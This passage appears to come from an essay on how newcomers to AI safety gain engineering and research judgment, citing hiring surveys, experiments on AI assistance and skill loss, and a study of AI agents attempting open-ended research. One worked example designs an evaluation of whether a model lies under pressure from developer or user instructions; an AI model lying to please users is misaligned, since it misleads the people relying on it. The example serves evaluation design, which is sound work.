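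Independence matters for engineers too. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggled most to find people who could own and lead work independently. Its description of a good engineer includes the ability to turn vague requirements into a working system. Newcomers who only take tasks with precise requirements get little practice at this, so clear specifications may limit what they learn about engineering as well as research.

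*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey of people running leading organisations in the field. They strongly advised job hunters to publish their work, and a merged pull request is public by default. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, a list that doesn't include people with research taste.

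The reports disagree partly because they cover different jobs. MATS Research concentrated on technical roles, while the survey that Barnes describes covered whole organisations. MATS Research and BlueDot Impact also train people for the field, which gives them an interest in finding gaps that training could fill. None of the three reports shows how much weight employers give to contributions to shared tools.

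The employers in the MATS Research interviews expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. They also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code without questioning it. A newcomer who practises only execution may therefore be training for a shrinking number of jobs, and learning to recognise bad design will probably keep them useful for longer.

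### What people learn when an AI writes the code

Newcomers who use AI may not learn the engineering either. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at the same time. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

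In research published by Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
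|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

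Weighted by the number of people, the first three groups averaged about 33%. The last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked more may have been more able or more interested, so this doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups are also tiny. But the difference is large, and a newcomer loses little by asking an agent to explain its code.

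Anthropic attributes the overall gap to people without AI running into more errors and learning by fixing them. The debugging scores fit this explanation, which would apply to tooling work too. A newcomer who has an agent fix every failed test skips the part of the task that would have taught her the most.

The experiment is limited evidence on this question. Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so it doesn't show what they remembered a month later. The quiz tested knowledge of a programming library and didn't ask participants to design an experiment. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, answered in a chat window, whereas today's coding agents can complete a whole pull request by themselves. Such agents may leave their users even less to learn from, but the experiment didn't test them.

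Other research points in a similar direction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, AI repeatedly improved people's immediate performance but left their later unassisted ability unchanged or lower. The results varied a lot with how people used the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Those participants may also have been learning more slowly to begin with. Solving logic puzzles is closer to research reasoning than learning a new library is, but it is still far from choosing between explanations of a strange result.

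*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to the teams of two elite competitions. The study suggests this is because competitions held without AI select people who use it to practise better and exclude those who use it to avoid practice. Both kinds of programmer can submit the same code with AI's help.

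Employers who look at merged pull requests have the same difficulty. The iOS developer's accepted evaluation shows that he and Claude Code could produce good work together, but not which of them solved the hard parts. His background suggests he could judge the code himself, and Inspect Evals required contributors to answer reviewers' comments themselves, which makes it harder to submit code they don't understand. A beginner could test her understanding by doing the next similar task without an agent.

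### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether engineering ability is enough to produce good research. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate computing budget to answer each question and write a paper. For each original paper, one of its authors then graded the agent's version.

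The agents did all the engineering the research required. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only a few times, for example to fix a fault in the agent software. When Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

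The agents handled some parts of research judgment better than others. Their first hypotheses were similar to the original authors', and they dealt with some anomalies. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

The agents were much worse at designing tests that could settle a question. They tried promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when they found no effect. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

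The agents also stopped at the wrong times. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The agents had AI reviewers check their drafts over many rounds, and their built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing the basic design. A newcomer could easily do the same with a port, by adding a note that the scores differ from the paper's instead of finding out why.

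The evidence is thin, since Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. A second agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the software around the first agent probably wasn't the main cause of its failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

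These results show that someone can complete the engineering of a research project without the judgment to make it worthwhile. They also suggest that engineering is easier to hand to an agent than judgment is, which makes practice in judgment more valuable to a newcomer. They don't show what a human learns from tooling work, because people can carry lessons from one task to the next in ways these agents may not.

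### Tasks that leave the newcomer a decision

A newcomer can get that practice by building a feature for her own experiment. Nanda created TransformerLens in much the same way, though on a far larger scale, because he needed it for his research.

Suppose an evaluation tests whether a model lies under pressure, and always puts the pressure in the developer's instructions. A newcomer wonders whether the model would lie more often if the pressure came from the user, so she adds an option that moves it to the user's message. Maintainers can review this like any other code, by checking that the option moves the text correctly.

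She still has to design the experiment. If the model lies more when the user applies the pressure, the cause may be a stronger tendency to please users or more weight on recent text. She could separate these explanations by adding several neutral exchanges after the user's message, so that the pressure is no longer recent. She should also decide in advance how many questions to run and how large a difference would convince her, because otherwise she may stop as soon as the results look interesting.

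She should first ask the maintainers whether they want the option, especially at Inspect Evals, where she would need their approval to submit any code. If they say no, she can keep the option in her own copy and still run the experiment.

Newcomers can also turn part of a published paper into an evaluation. BlueDot Impact published an account by a software engineer who did this as a first AI safety project, in a one-week sprint in December 2025. The engineer chose a paper on debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a weaker model judges between them. The full method was too complicated for a week, so the engineer kept the basic debate and left out extras such as generating several arguments and using the best one. Basic tasks still took time, and the engineer spent an hour or two on a problem with security certificates.

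The engineer had to choose the paper and decide which parts of the method to keep, and mentors were available to discuss the choice. The account ends with the simplified version running. A good next step would be to test whether the omitted parts matter by having the judge decide the same questions twice, first with one argument per side and then with the best of several arguments per side. Running the paper's code from start to finish cost about $35, so a small comparison should be affordable.

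Maintainers could also write issues that specify a question but not how to answer it, such as whether a scorer unfairly marks down long replies. Or they could plant a few faults in a copy of a working evaluation and ask newcomers to find them from the results. The maintainers would already know what the faults were, so they could give quick feedback on how each newcomer investigated. If preparing the exercise took six hours and 20 people used it, maintainers would spend 18 minutes per person, plus the time for feedback.

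Most of these tasks need more help from an experienced researcher than a bug fix does, because automated tests can't check whether a newcomer's question was worth asking. The researcher could limit this help to half an hour on the plan and half an hour on the results. In a programme like the Inspect Evals cohorts, the researcher could comment when the manager reviews each plan. Coding agents may free some of the newcomer's time for the experiment, but she still has to understand the code well enough to tell a surprising result from a bug.
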